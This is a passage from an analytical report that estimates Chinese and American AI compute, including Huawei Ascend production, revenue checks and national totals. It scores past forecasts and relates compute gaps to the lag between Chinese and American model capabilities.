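Power alone is a poor guide to compute, as the building expected in 2028 shows. It will use the Ascend 950 and would add 135 megawatts but only 37,000 H100e, or about 270 H100e per megawatt. The buildings already running have nearly 480 H100e per megawatt, and applying that ratio to the new building would give an estimate of 64,000 H100e.

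The 90 percent interval for the campus today is 36,000 to 141,000 H100e. Spare cooling units would make a building look more powerful than it is. The occupancy rate describes the whole Horinger New Area, the development zone around the campus, so Huawei's AI buildings could be fuller or emptier. If they were full, the central estimate would rise to about 107,000.

Horinger is only a weak check on Huawei's production. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026, so the campus would hold about 11 percent of them, which Cottier and Bye consider plausible. But if Huawei had sold only half as many, the share would be 23 percent, which isn't obviously too high for a flagship site. The check is also partly circular, because the assumption about which chips the campus holds came from the same sales estimates.

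The other 800,000 or so 910Cs would fill more than seven campuses of this size. Cottier and Bye searched China's major data center hubs and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. If the sales estimate is right, most of the chips must be in smaller data centers, which are harder to find.

These problems affect the comparison with the United States less. The world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much compute as Horinger. Even if Horinger were at the top of its range, Colossus 2 would have about eight times as much.

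### Dividing revenue by price

Reuters' *Huawei expects AI chip revenue to jump at least 60% this year* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Huawei's AI chips brought in $7.5 billion in 2025. Huawei expected about $12 billion in 2026, based on orders it had already received. Both figures come from unnamed sources.

In January 2026, a 910C cost about 90,000 yuan ($13,000) and a 950PR about 60,000 yuan ($9,000). RTHK's *Huawei ascends in chip stakes with giant orders* (2026) gives a range of 50,000 to 70,000 yuan for the 950PR. At these prices, $7.5 billion would buy about 580,000 910Cs and $12 billion about 1.3 million 950PRs. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascends in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026.

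Several things could explain the shortfall in 2025. Some of the chips were 910Bs, which presumably cost less, and large customers may have paid less than the quoted price. Chips that Huawei installs in its own data centers, such as the one at Horinger, may not count as sales.

For 2026, a forecaster can divide revenue by the price of compute instead of guessing the mix of chips. The 910C and the 950PR both cost about $17,000 to $18,000 per H100e in January, so $12 billion in revenue corresponds to just under 700,000 H100e, whichever chip customers buy. Epoch AI estimates 880,000 for the year, or about 720,000 without the 950DT, which Huawei planned to release only in the fourth quarter and which was probably not among the orders.

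IFP's lower estimate of Huawei's 2026 output, 155,000 to 400,000 H100e, is harder to reconcile with this revenue. To earn $12 billion from 400,000 H100e, Huawei would have to charge $30,000 for each. Part of the revenue could also come from servers and network equipment, or from chips made in earlier years. If a quarter of it came from other equipment, the chips would amount to about 520,000 H100e, still above IFP's range.

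The close match with Epoch AI's figure is partly luck. The price of a 950PR had risen to over 80,000 yuan by September, and at that price $12 billion would buy only about a million of them. Orders also become revenue only when Huawei delivers the chips. The two figures may also share a source. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* gives both the revenue forecast and the production target behind half of Epoch AI's chip count. If both come from the same Huawei plan, their agreement shows only that the plan is consistent.

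Nvidia's revenue is the firmest figure on the American side. It reported $115.8 billion for its latest quarter, of which $107.6 billion came from data centers. At that rate, its data center business takes in about as much in ten days as Huawei expects from AI chips in all of 2026. AiSeek's *NVIDIA posts record $115.8 billion in revenue* (2026), an online news summary, mentions an accounting investigation by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The investigation would make the figure less reliable if it concerned how Nvidia records its sales, but accounting errors would hardly change a gap this large.

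Converting Nvidia's dollars into chips is less certain. According to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), revenue rose 20 percent from the previous quarter, so Nvidia took in about $212 billion over the six months to October 25. If 93 percent of that came from data centers, that $197 billion would buy 4.9 million chips at $40,000 each. Epoch AI expects 5.9 million for all of 2026. Some of the revenue came from network equipment, and the newest chips probably cost more than $40,000, but the comparison suggests that Epoch AI's figure for Nvidia is more likely too low than too high.

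Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter assumes no revenue from data center chips in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a digest of the company's filing. In the spring, Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia had not shipped any H200s there, because the US government required buyers to use the chips inside China while the Chinese government told companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their overseas operations. Nvidia would have recorded smuggled or rented chips as sales to customers elsewhere, so its accounts can't show them.

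### National totals

Chinese officials also publish totals. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, cites 788 exaflops of 16-bit computing power by June 2025. One exaflop is a quintillion operations per second, about what 1,000 H100s can do, so the total is roughly 790,000 H100e. The market research firm IDC expected 1,037 exaflops by the end of 2025. A reader's comment under ChinaTalk's estimate cites a Chinese government speech that gives 1,590 exaflops for the same date.

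If the figure in the speech also refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100e, close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk counts inside China. But it is about 50% higher than IDC's projection, which suggests the two use different definitions. An official count might also leave out smuggled chips, which make up a quarter of ChinaTalk's 1.8 million.

For ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino also made an estimate from demand, based on how much compute China would need to train and run its models. He did not see the chip count until both estimates were finished. Both came to about 2.8 million H100e, including chips rented abroad. A demand estimate can include chips that no one has traced, but it depends on how efficiently labs use their hardware. The chip count alone has a 90 percent interval of 1.8 million to 4.8 million H100e, so such close agreement was partly luck.

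### Comparing the leading labs

IFP's December 2026 study, *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China* by Pilz and Khan, estimates that the top five American labs have 10 times as much compute as the top five Chinese labs, with an 80 percent interval of 6 to 18. For the two countries as a whole, the ratio is 11 when chips count toward the country they are in, and 8.1 when they count toward the home country of the company using them. If the American total were the same in both counts, chips rented abroad would add about 36 percent to the compute inside China, compared with 56 percent in ChinaTalk's estimate.

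Pilz and Khan's ratio is only 6.2 when measured by memory bandwidth, probably because China's H20s and Ascends are relatively stronger on bandwidth than on arithmetic speed.

A combined ratio for five labs can hide large differences among them. If ByteDance's largest cluster with Oracle reached the 250,000 B300-equivalents that Grunewald thought possible, it would be more than a third of the 670,000 in IFP's December estimate of rented compute. DeepSeek's own infrastructure, by contrast, runs on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to Tom's Hardware. If ByteDance had half of the Chinese group's compute, the other four labs together would face a gap of 20 to 1.

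*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) considers the objection that China could narrow the gap with any single American lab by pooling its compute. At a ratio of 10 to 1 between the top five American labs and the top five Chinese labs, pooling all the Chinese labs' compute would give China a project half the size of the average American lab in that group. The usable total would be smaller, because the chips are in many places and of several makes.

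Pilz and Khan argue for tighter export controls, so they have an interest in how large and valuable the American lead appears, but writers with other aims give similar figures. Parrack, who argues that the United States has room to slow the development of its most advanced AI, puts the national ratio at 9 to 1. *America and China*, an essay in the Hoover Institution's Freedom Frequency, puts it at roughly 7 to 1. These figures may not be independent, because many public estimates draw on Epoch AI's chip data.

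### Why production gaps are larger

IFP has also published an estimate of a much larger gap. Testimony from the Hudson Institute quotes IFP's estimate that the United States would produce 6.89 million B300-equivalents in 2026, 43 to 111 times what IFP estimated for Huawei. Epoch AI puts the gap between Nvidia and Huawei at about 25 times. Neither estimate conflicts with a ratio of 8 or 11, because Chinese labs use many chips that Huawei didn't make.

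The table calculates the difference for the end of 2025 using ChinaTalk's estimates for China and a world total of 20 million H100e. American companies designed 96 percent of that total, according to Stanford figures quoted by the American Action Forum, and the United States has received about 72 percent of new compute since 2022.

| What the comparison covers | China, million H100e | United States, million H100e | Ratio |
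|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's chips and American-designed chips | 0.7 | 19.2 | 27 |
| All Chinese-designed and American-designed chips | 0.9 | 19.2 | 21 |
| Chips inside each country | 1.8 | 14.4 | 8 |
| The same, plus chips that Chinese companies rent abroad | 2.8 | 14.4 | 5 |

Including other Chinese chipmakers lowers the ratio of American to Chinese compute only modestly. Including imports lowers it far more, because legal and smuggled chips double the compute inside China. The American total also falls at this step, because many American-designed chips are in other countries. Counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad then lowers the ratio from 8 to 5, although the true ratio by user would be somewhat higher, because American companies also use data centers abroad.

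The choice of number format also widens some production gaps. Epoch AI's figure of 23 million H100e for Nvidia in 2026 counts the B300's 4-bit speed. Using 8-bit speed instead could lower it to about 17 million, while Huawei's 880,000 would barely change. Nvidia's output would then be about 19 times Huawei's instead of 25 times.

Legal purchases account for a quarter of the compute installed inside China, but new ones have almost stopped since the H20 lost its license. The ratio of American to Chinese compute therefore rises as American data centers keep growing.

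Adding other American designers in proportion to their share at the end of 2025 raises Nvidia's 17 to 23 million H100e for 2026 to roughly 24 to 33 million. If 78 percent goes to the United States, as in the first half of the year, the American stock would grow from 14.4 million to between 33 and 40 million. IFP's October forecast put China's total for 2026 at 4.6 million, including 1 million rented. The ratio of American to Chinese compute would then be between 9 and 11 by location and between 7 and 9 by user, close to Pilz and Khan's 11 and 8.1. The Chinese total comes from the same institute as their ratios, so the calculation mainly tests the American side.

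Rented chips could change the ratio faster than Huawei's chip production could. If Chinese companies lost all their rented chips under the November rule, Pilz and Khan's ratio by user would rise from 8.1 to about 11. It would rise further if American companies took over those chips.

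## How past forecasts turned out

Some forecasts of Chinese AI compute are now old enough to compare with later estimates. The scores below give each error as a factor, so a forecast of 200,000 chips is too low by a factor of 4 if the later estimate is 800,000.

No one outside Huawei has counted its chips, so the later estimates come mostly from Epoch AI, which estimated 800,000 Ascend chips for 2025, about 600,000 of them 910Cs, and 1.5 million for 2026. It made the 2026 estimate in September 2026, before the year was over.

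### Huawei's output in 2025

The lowest forecast came from Jeffrey Kessler, the US Commerce Department official in charge of export controls. He told a House subcommittee on June 12, 2025, that Huawei's production capacity for 2025 would be "at or below 200,000" Ascend chips, according to Reuters' *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* (2025). The official record of the hearing is the House's *Bureau of Industry and Security Fiscal Year 2026 Budget* (2025). Epoch AI's later estimate is at least four times as high.

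As others repeated the figure, it changed from an upper limit on Huawei's capacity to a forecast of China's total output. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reported that Huawei would be able to make "just 200,000". By December, CFR wrote that the Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips.

Kessler may also have been counting only chips with Chinese-made dies. J.P. Morgan expected Huawei to get 600,000 to 650,000 dies from Chinese factories, enough for about 225,000 to 245,000 910Cs at two dies per chip and a packaging yield of 75 percent. If Kessler was counting only those chips, his figure was nearly right, and the rest of the gap came from Huawei's stockpile of TSMC dies. But his statement, as Reuters quotes it, includes no such limit.

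Six weeks later, Blablová and Rahman cited a reported Huawei target of 400,000 Ascends for the year and added that production might be lower, because industry sources thought SMIC's yields were worse than reported. Actual production that year was probably twice the target.

The best early forecast came from the Japanese bank Mizuho. TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) reports that the bank expected Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend chips that year, which is within 15 percent of Epoch AI's estimate. Mizuho may have been partly lucky, because TechNode described SMIC as mass-producing the 910C with a yield of about 30 percent, but many of the dies had come from TSMC.

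In September 2025, two accounts of Huawei's chip supply for the year still differed by a factor of two. SemiAnalysis expected 805,000 Ascends, including 653,000 910Cs, and called the 200,000 figure "significantly off the mark". Bloomberg's sources said Huawei had told customers it could sell 200,000 910Cs by the end of the year and had reserved another 100,000, mainly for its own cloud business (carried by Gulf News as *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*).

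CFR's December forecast had a middle case of 400,000 chips in 2025 and an aggressive case of 800,000, which is now the standard estimate. CFR described the aggressive case as double the highest public estimate, but SemiAnalysis had published a figure of 805,000 three months earlier. CFR instead credited SemiAnalysis with an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025, limited by memory. SemiAnalysis' September report gives a similar range, 250,000 to 300,000, but for 2026. CFR may have mistaken the year, or it may have relied on a different SemiAnalysis publication.

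### Huawei's output in 2026

Bloomberg's sources said Huawei planned to make 600,000 910Cs in 2026 and 100,000 of a new chip with four dies. Those 700,000 chips would contain 1.6 million dies, the figure in the story. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million counts chips rather than dies, so the plan was for less than half as many chips as Epoch AI estimated. Epoch AI's 1.5 million chips contain about 3 million processor dies.

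SemiAnalysis expected Huawei's production to fall in 2026 unless the company obtained more smuggled memory, because Chinese HBM would be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to almost double. The forecasts differ mainly because of the 950PR, which makes up half of Epoch AI's count and uses the kind of slower memory that SemiAnalysis had dismissed.

SemiAnalysis did better at forecasting how many chips Chinese HBM could support. It predicted 250,000 to 300,000, and Epoch AI expects 240,000. The match is partly luck, because the chips in Epoch AI's count need half as many HBM stacks each. SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to make 2 million stacks, while Epoch AI's count implies about 1.4 million. If no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume by late November, as Downing reported, the real number is even lower. SemiAnalysis therefore probably overestimated Chinese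 memory production and underestimated the number of Huawei chips.

The table puts these forecasts together with two from earlier sections. The rows marked H100e compare computing power instead of chip counts.

| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Later estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **For 2025** | | | |
| Mizuho, May 2025 | 700,000 | 800,000 | 1.1 times too low |
| Kessler, June 2025 | At most 200,000 | 800,000 | At least 4 times too low |
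| Target cited by Blablová and Rahman, July 2025 | 400,000 | 800,000 | 2 times too low |
| Bloomberg's sources, September 2025 | 300,000 910Cs | 600,000 910Cs | 2 times too low |
| SemiAnalysis, September 2025 | 805,000 | 800,000 | About right |
| CFR, middle case, December 2025 | 400,000 | 800,000 | 2 times too low |
| CFR, aggressive case, December 2025 | 800,000 | 800,000 | About right |
| **For 2026** | | | |
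| SemiAnalysis, without more smuggled memory, September 2025 | 250,000–300,000 | 1.5 million | 5 to 6 times too low |
| Bloomberg's sources, September 2025 | 700,000 | 1.5 million | 2.1 times too low |
| CFR, middle case, December 2025 | 1 million | 1.5 million | 1.5 times too low |
| CFR, aggressive case, December 2025 | 2 million | 1.5 million | 1.3 times too high |
| Grunewald | 200,000 H100e | 880,000 H100e | 4.4 times too low |
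| IFP | 155,000–400,000 H100e | 880,000 H100e | 2.2 to 5.7 times too low |

SemiAnalysis' forecast for 2026 assumed no smuggled memory, so comparing it with all 1.5 million chips overstates its error. Without the 230,000 chips that Epoch AI attributes to smuggling, the total is still more than 4 times the forecast.

Nearly all the errors are underestimates, but the table's 13 rows are weaker evidence of a general bias than they appear, because they cover only two years of one company's production. Forecasters who underestimated Huawei's foreign stockpiles were likely to be too low for 2025, and those who overlooked the 950PR were likely to be too low for 2026.

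### H200 exports and Grunewald's total

Grunewald gave a 70 percent chance that exports of Nvidia's H200 to China would reach the US cap. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, by the think tank IAPS, put the cap at 890,000 chips and estimated that Nvidia could easily reach it if BIS approved the licenses.

Some H200s did reach China. Legis1 describes a House hearing on July 14, 2026 as the first official confirmation that shipments had begun. Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200, in the quarter to late October and then stopped. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) quotes Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, as saying the company would ship no more of them.

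If each H200 cost between $25,000 and $40,000, the $2.4 billion bought 60,000 to 96,000 chips, or 7 to 11 percent of the 890,000-chip cap. Sales before late July would add to this, but even at the lower price, Nvidia would have had to sell more than $20 billion of H200s to reach the cap.

The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25. Grunewald's 70 percent scores 0.49 if exports miss the cap, as now seems almost certain. A single result is weak evidence about his judgment, since an event with a 30 percent chance should happen about three times in ten.

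Grunewald's forecast for China's total supply was much more accurate than his forecasts for its parts. His median forecast was that China would acquire 320,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, including about 190,000 from H200s and 80,000 from Ascends made in China. At 2.5 H100e per B300, Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei is about 350,000 B300-equivalents, and $2.4 billion of H200s adds between 24,000 and 38,000. Including Grunewald's own figure of roughly 50,000 for smuggled and proxy-made chips, the total is about 430,000, which is 1.3 times his median and within his range of 150,000 to 600,000.

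The forecast total was fairly accurate because he overestimated the number of H200s and underestimated the number of Ascends. Those errors do not cancel for a lab that can train on Nvidia chips but struggles with Huawei's. The forecast was also wrong about whether US policy or Chinese memory would matter more in 2026, an error that can't be seen from the total alone.

### AI 2027 and China's share of world compute

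*AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025, included a compute forecast. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projected that the world would have 18 million H100 equivalents (H100e) at the end of 2025, 40 million at the end of 2026 and 100 million at the end of 2027. China would continue to use about 13 percent of the total.

The forecast of the world total for 2025 was close. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of that year and that about 16 million were running. Adding the 24 to 33 million H100e of American-designed chips that the previous section estimated for 2026 brings the total to between 44 and 53 million, excluding Chinese chips. Dean's forecast of 40 million therefore looks 10 to 25 percent too low.

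Dean's figure of 13 percent of the world's compute for China implies 2.3 million H100e at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk estimates 2.8 million, or 14 percent. The two totals also break down similarly. Dean estimated that China's four largest technology companies owned 9 percent of the world's compute in late 2024, and he assumed that China also used half of what the rest of the world owned outside the United States, much of it in Malaysia and Singapore. ChinaTalk puts 9 percent inside China and another 5 percent in rented data centers abroad.

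ChinaTalk's figure is very uncertain, so the match is less impressive than it looks. ChinaTalk is confident only that the figure is the right order of magnitude. Its companion article on demand starts from a minimum of 558,000 H100e for training and running Chinese models, then assumes that the whole fleet is only 20 percent utilized, which gives 2.8 million. The estimate would be 1.9 million at 30 percent utilization and 1.4 million at 40 percent. At 1.4 million, China's share would be 7 percent, about half of Dean's forecast.

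Dean's forecast implies 5.2 million H100e for China at the end of 2026, about 1.1 times IFP's October forecast of 4.6 million. But the rest of the world added more compute than he expected, which leaves China with roughly 8 to 10 percent of global compute instead of the 13 percent he forecast. His forecast of China's share will therefore probably turn out less accurate than his forecast of the absolute amount.

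*Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project's follow-up to its scenario, gave slightly different numbers. It estimated that the United States had 75 percent of advanced chips in 2024 and China had 15 percent, and it expected little change through 2027. The American figure has held up well. By Epoch AI's count, the United States has received 72 percent of new compute since 2022 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026.

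The same article predicted that China would begin concentrating its compute in 2026, until a single national project controlled 10 percent of the world's total. There is little sign of this. In IFP's December study, Chinese compute was still divided among competing labs, and Parrack treated a pooled Chinese project as a hypothetical case. The assumption was partly meant to be generous to China, so if it is wrong, the predicted American lead would be larger.

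A forum post, *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, objected that Dean's production forecast "basically completely ignores China". The objection is fair for his production section, which models TSMC, SK Hynix and Nvidia in detail. In his section on who owns and uses the chips, Dean did write that Chinese production would grow but stay about three years behind Nvidia in quality. Leaving out a detailed model of SMIC did little harm to a forecast of China's total compute in 2025, since most of that compute came from American chips. It would matter more in a forecast for 2028 if Chinese labs lose access to those chips.

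### How accurate are forecasts with better data?

Misses by a factor of two would be weak evidence about Huawei if analysts were equally wrong about other chip companies. For comparison, the table shows six forecasts of companies or totals with better evidence.

| Forecast | Predicted | Later figure | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's AI chips in 2025, from its chief executive | 4–5 million | 4.5 million | About right |
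| Nvidia's AI chips in 2026, from CFR | 6.75 million | 5.9 million | 1.1 times too high |
| World compute sold by the end of 2025, from Dean | 18 million H100e | 20 million H100e | 1.1 times too low |
| Google's compute at the end of 2025, from Dean | 4 million H100e | 5 million H100e | 1.25 times too low |
| ASML's 2026 sales, from ASML | €34–39 billion | €44–45 billion | 1.2 times too low |
| CXMT's monthly DRAM wafers at the end of 2025, from SemiAnalysis | 300,000 | 265,000 | 1.1 times too high |

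The figure for Google combines Dean's estimate for the end of 2024 with the compute he expected Google to add in 2025. The later figure comes from Epoch AI's work on chip ownership. ASML's row compares its original forecast, from January 2026, with its latest one, because the year isn't over.

These errors were mostly 10 to 25 percent. Nvidia, Google and ASML publish accounts and spending plans, and Nvidia's chief executive knew its order book. CXMT is harder to observe, and both of its figures come from SemiAnalysis, but its total capacity depends mostly on factories and tools that analysts can track. The errors for Huawei were often 100 to 300 percent. Huawei's secrecy and hidden supplies of parts explain those errors better than the unpredictability of the chip industry, which accounts for only a small part of them.

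Forecasts for CXMT also show how fast errors grow with time. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis expected the company to reach 490,000 wafers a month in 2030. Nine months later, Wang and colleagues at the same firm forecast 500,000 at the end of 2028, about two years earlier, although they had lowered the figure for the end of 2025.

### Missed deadlines and surprise products

Forecasts of when Chinese companies will master a technology have a different record from forecasts of Huawei's output. In two cases, the developers or their government were too optimistic. China's 2015 roadmap called for domestic immersion lithography machines by 2025, but in October 2025 no Chinese company had a commercially viable one. CXMT planned to mass-produce HBM3 in the first half of 2026, but was still having trouble with it in June.

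Outsiders have also been too pessimistic, most famously about SMIC. When Huawei released its 2023 phone, commentators disputed whether SMIC could make 7-nanometer chips in volume. Some put the yield at 10 percent, which would have made it very hard to supply tens of millions of phones.

In these cases, as with the forecasts for 2025 and 2026, Huawei has repeatedly sold more products than outsiders expected, while Chinese substitutes for the hardest-to-replace foreign components have arrived late. Huawei could keep selling despite the delays because it had foreign dies and memory in storage and was willing to sell a chip with slower memory.

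Extending past trends has also caused errors. Blablová and Rahman found in July 2025 that the memory bandwidth of Chinese chips had grown by 24 percent a year since 2017, compared with 13 percent for other chips. They thought Chinese chips could catch up as soon as the next generation if the trend continued and HBM controls did not prevent it. But at those rates, the 2.5-fold gap between Nvidia's B200 and Huawei's 910C would take about ten years to close. The gap has since widened to 5.5-fold, with Nvidia's Rubin at 22 terabytes a second and Huawei's 950DT at 4.

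Forecasts based on published roadmaps have been more consistent. In September 2025 the brokerage Bernstein estimated, according to Gulf News, that Huawei's 950 would have 6 percent of the performance of Nvidia's VR200, a gap of about 17-fold. CFR projected a 17-fold gap by late 2027, and Epoch AI's latest figure is 17.5. All three rely on the companies' announced plans, so their agreement doesn't show whether either company will deliver on time.

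Bernstein has also forecast that China will have a surplus of AI chips by 2028, which is too early to score. The evidence from 2026 points against it, since Huawei admitted in September that it could not keep up with demand and Chinese chip prices were rising. But a surplus depends on demand as well as supply. If Chinese labs ran short of money, or if Beijing made companies buy domestic chips they did not want to use, unsold Ascend chips could accumulate even with production well below Nvidia's. A fair test of the forecast would be whether chip prices fall and inventories grow, not just whether production reaches a target.

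### Counts of chips and shares of Nvidia's output

Forecasts of Huawei's output as a percentage of Nvidia's appear to have been more accurate than forecasts of its chip count. CFR's aggressive case was 5 percent in 2025 and 4 percent in 2026. Epoch AI's chip estimates imply that Huawei made a little over 500,000 H100 equivalents in 2025. Nvidia made 9 to 10 million if four-fifths of its 4.5 million chips were from the Blackwell generation and the rest were H100s or similar. Huawei's output was then between 5 and 6 percent of Nvidia's. For 2026, Epoch AI puts the figure just under 4 percent.

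CFR's forecast that Huawei's output would be 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 was so close because it overestimated both companies' output by similar factors. It assumed that Huawei would make 1 million 910Cs and 1 million 950s, or about 1.3 million H100e, roughly 1.5 times Epoch AI's estimate. The 4 percent figure then implies that CFR expected Nvidia to make about 32 million H100e, 1.4 times Epoch AI's estimate.

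Other forecasts of the share were no more accurate than the chip counts behind them. IFP's range for 2026 equals 1 to 2 percent of US production. Epoch AI's Huawei figure is about 3 to 4 percent of the American-designed total. Kessler's forecast of 200,000 chips would have been less than 2 percent of Nvidia's 2025 output, so he was off by a factor of three or more on this measure too.

The conclusion that Huawei would make only a few percent as much compute as Nvidia did hold up. Overturning it would take a much larger error than any in the table. To reach even half of Nvidia's output in 2026, Huawei would have to make 13 times as much compute as Epoch AI estimates.

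The same uncertainty can change the answer to a less clear-cut question. IAPS calculated that exporting 890,000 H200s would increase China's processing power by more than 250 percent over its projected 2026 baseline. Since an H200 counts as one H100e, that baseline was at most about 356,000 H100e. It apparently represents the supply China would otherwise have added that year. If the baseline were instead Epoch AI's figure of 880,000 H100e for Huawei alone, the same exports would have increased the year's supply by about 100 percent. Both increases are large, but an official deciding whether to approve the sale might weigh them differently.

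### How far to trust these scores

The largest problem is that the later figures are also estimates. Epoch AI based its estimate of Huawei's 2025 output on the work of outside analysts. If SemiAnalysis was one of them, its near-perfect score comes partly from comparing its forecast with its own work. Output is disputed even for past years. For 2024, Blablová and Rahman cited reports that Huawei made 200,000 910Bs, while SemiAnalysis counted 507,000 Ascends, most of them 910Bs.

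The scores for 2025 therefore depend on which total is right.

| Forecast | If Huawei made 400,000 | If it made 600,000 | If it made 800,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler, at most 200,000 | 2 times too low | 3 times too low | 4 times too low |
| Reported target, 400,000 | Correct | 1.5 times too low | 2 times too low |
| Mizuho, 700,000 | 1.8 times too high | 1.2 times too high | 1.1 times too low |
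| SemiAnalysis, 805,000 | 2 times too high | 1.3 times too high | About right |

Huawei's reported 2025 revenue of $7.5 billion fits 600,000 chips best, although 800,000 is still possible. Kessler's figure of 200,000 would mean $37,500 per chip, almost three times the price of a 910C in January 2026, so it is hard to reconcile with the revenue if he meant all of Huawei's chips.

The later estimate for 2026 is also a forecast, and half of it is Huawei's target for the 950PR. If Huawei sells only 400,000 of them, the total falls to 1.15 million. CFR's middle case would then be only about 15 percent too low, and its aggressive case would be 1.7 times the total.

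A forecast can also look wrong because it counts something different from the figure it is compared with. "Production" can mean processor dies, finished packages or chips delivered to customers. Bloomberg's sources said that Huawei's projections included dies in its inventory, so a die made in 2024 could count toward 2025 or 2026. The tables also include some figures that were not meant as forecasts. CFR offered its aggressive case as an upper limit on what Huawei might do, and its calculation that 3 million H200s could go to China in 2026 was an illustration. Scoring that calculation against the $2.4 billion that Nvidia sold would be unfair.

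Forecasters borrow from one another, so agreement between their forecasts is weaker evidence than it would be if they worked independently. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, for example, draws heavily on the *AI 2027* projections, so if both turn out right, that should count as roughly one success rather than two.

The people behind these numbers also have a stake in them. Kessler ran the agency responsible for the controls, and a low figure made the controls look effective, although he warned in the same testimony that China was "catching up quickly". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that China was "right behind us" while he was lobbying for permission to sell the H20 there. An export ban seemed less useful the stronger Huawei looked. CFR argues for keeping the controls, and SemiAnalysis argues for tightening them.

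Those interests do not predict the errors very well. SemiAnalysis and CFR both favored strict controls, but their estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differed by a factor of two. The targets attributed to Huawei were too low, although the company might be expected to exaggerate. It may have wanted to avoid drawing attention to its foreign parts, or its sources may have known only part of its plans. Raising every American official's figure and lowering every Huawei figure would have made the errors in Huawei's targets worse.

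## Whether less compute has meant weaker models

Forecasts of a lab's compute matter mainly because compute should affect how good the lab's models are. The simplest assumption is that a model's capability depends only on how much compute its developer uses to train it. Under that assumption, a lab with less compute makes the same progress as the leader, but later.

Suppose the leader's training compute grows g-fold a year and a second lab always has 1/R as much. The second lab reaches any given amount of compute L years after the leader, where g to the power of L equals R. Solving for L gives:

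Lag in years = ln(R) ÷ ln(g)

If R is 10, Pilz and Khan's ratio for the top five labs in each country, and g is 4.5, the lag is about 18 months.

The value of g is uncertain. In Epoch AI's data on American and Chinese models, OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, took 21 trillion trillion operations to train, and xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, took 500 trillion trillion, which implies growth of about 3.9-fold a year. But GPT-5, which OpenAI released a month after Grok 4, took about 66 trillion trillion, so OpenAI's training compute grew 1.6-fold a year. Epoch AI labels the estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative.

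The table gives the predicted lag in months for several values of g, including 2.5, the yearly growth of AI compute sold worldwide. The outer columns use the ends of Pilz and Khan's 80 percent interval.

| Yearly growth of the leader's compute | R = 6 | R = 10 | R = 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 23 | 30 | 38 |
| 3.9-fold | 16 | 20 | 25 |
| 4.5-fold | 14 | 18 | 23 |

Because the formula uses the logarithm of R, errors in a compute forecast have a limited effect on the lag. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, doubling R adds only five and a half months. Even so, every figure in the table is at least 14 months, and nearly all the measured lags are shorter.

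### How far behind the models are

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day since 2023, it calculates how long ago the best American model scored no higher than the best Chinese model on that day, treating scores within one point as equal. This lag averaged seven months through 2025. It ranged from four to 14 months, and was longest just before a Chinese model surpassed GPT-4 in May 2024. In December 2025 the lag was about eight months, because no Chinese model had yet surpassed OpenAI's o3, which came out in April.

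Epoch AI has a similar comparison for 2026 between closed models and open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have been an average of four months and eight points behind the best closed ones since January. It also finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate a gain of eight points would take seven months. The four-month and seven-month figures can both be right if the leading models improved faster than the trend in 2026.

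The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, found a longer lag of about eight months when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, placing the model roughly level with GPT-5 (CAISI, 2026). CAISI assigns each model a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The model's chance of success is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, and the chance is 50 percent when θ equals δ. CAISI estimates these values together from the models' results, with equal weight for cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

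DeepSeek's own results would put V4 only about two months behind. The difference comes largely from the choice of tests. On a 2025 mathematics competition, V4 scored 97 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not, so unpublished tests deserve more weight. CAISI also chose its tests before seeing the results.

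The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts recent open models four to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Clark (2026) notes in *Import AI 465* that this result comes from 70 narrow tasks and that the gap is somewhat longer on simulated multi-step attacks.

| Evidence | What it compares | Lag in months |
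|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, 2023–2025 | 7 on average, range 4–14 |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models since January 2026 | 4 on average |
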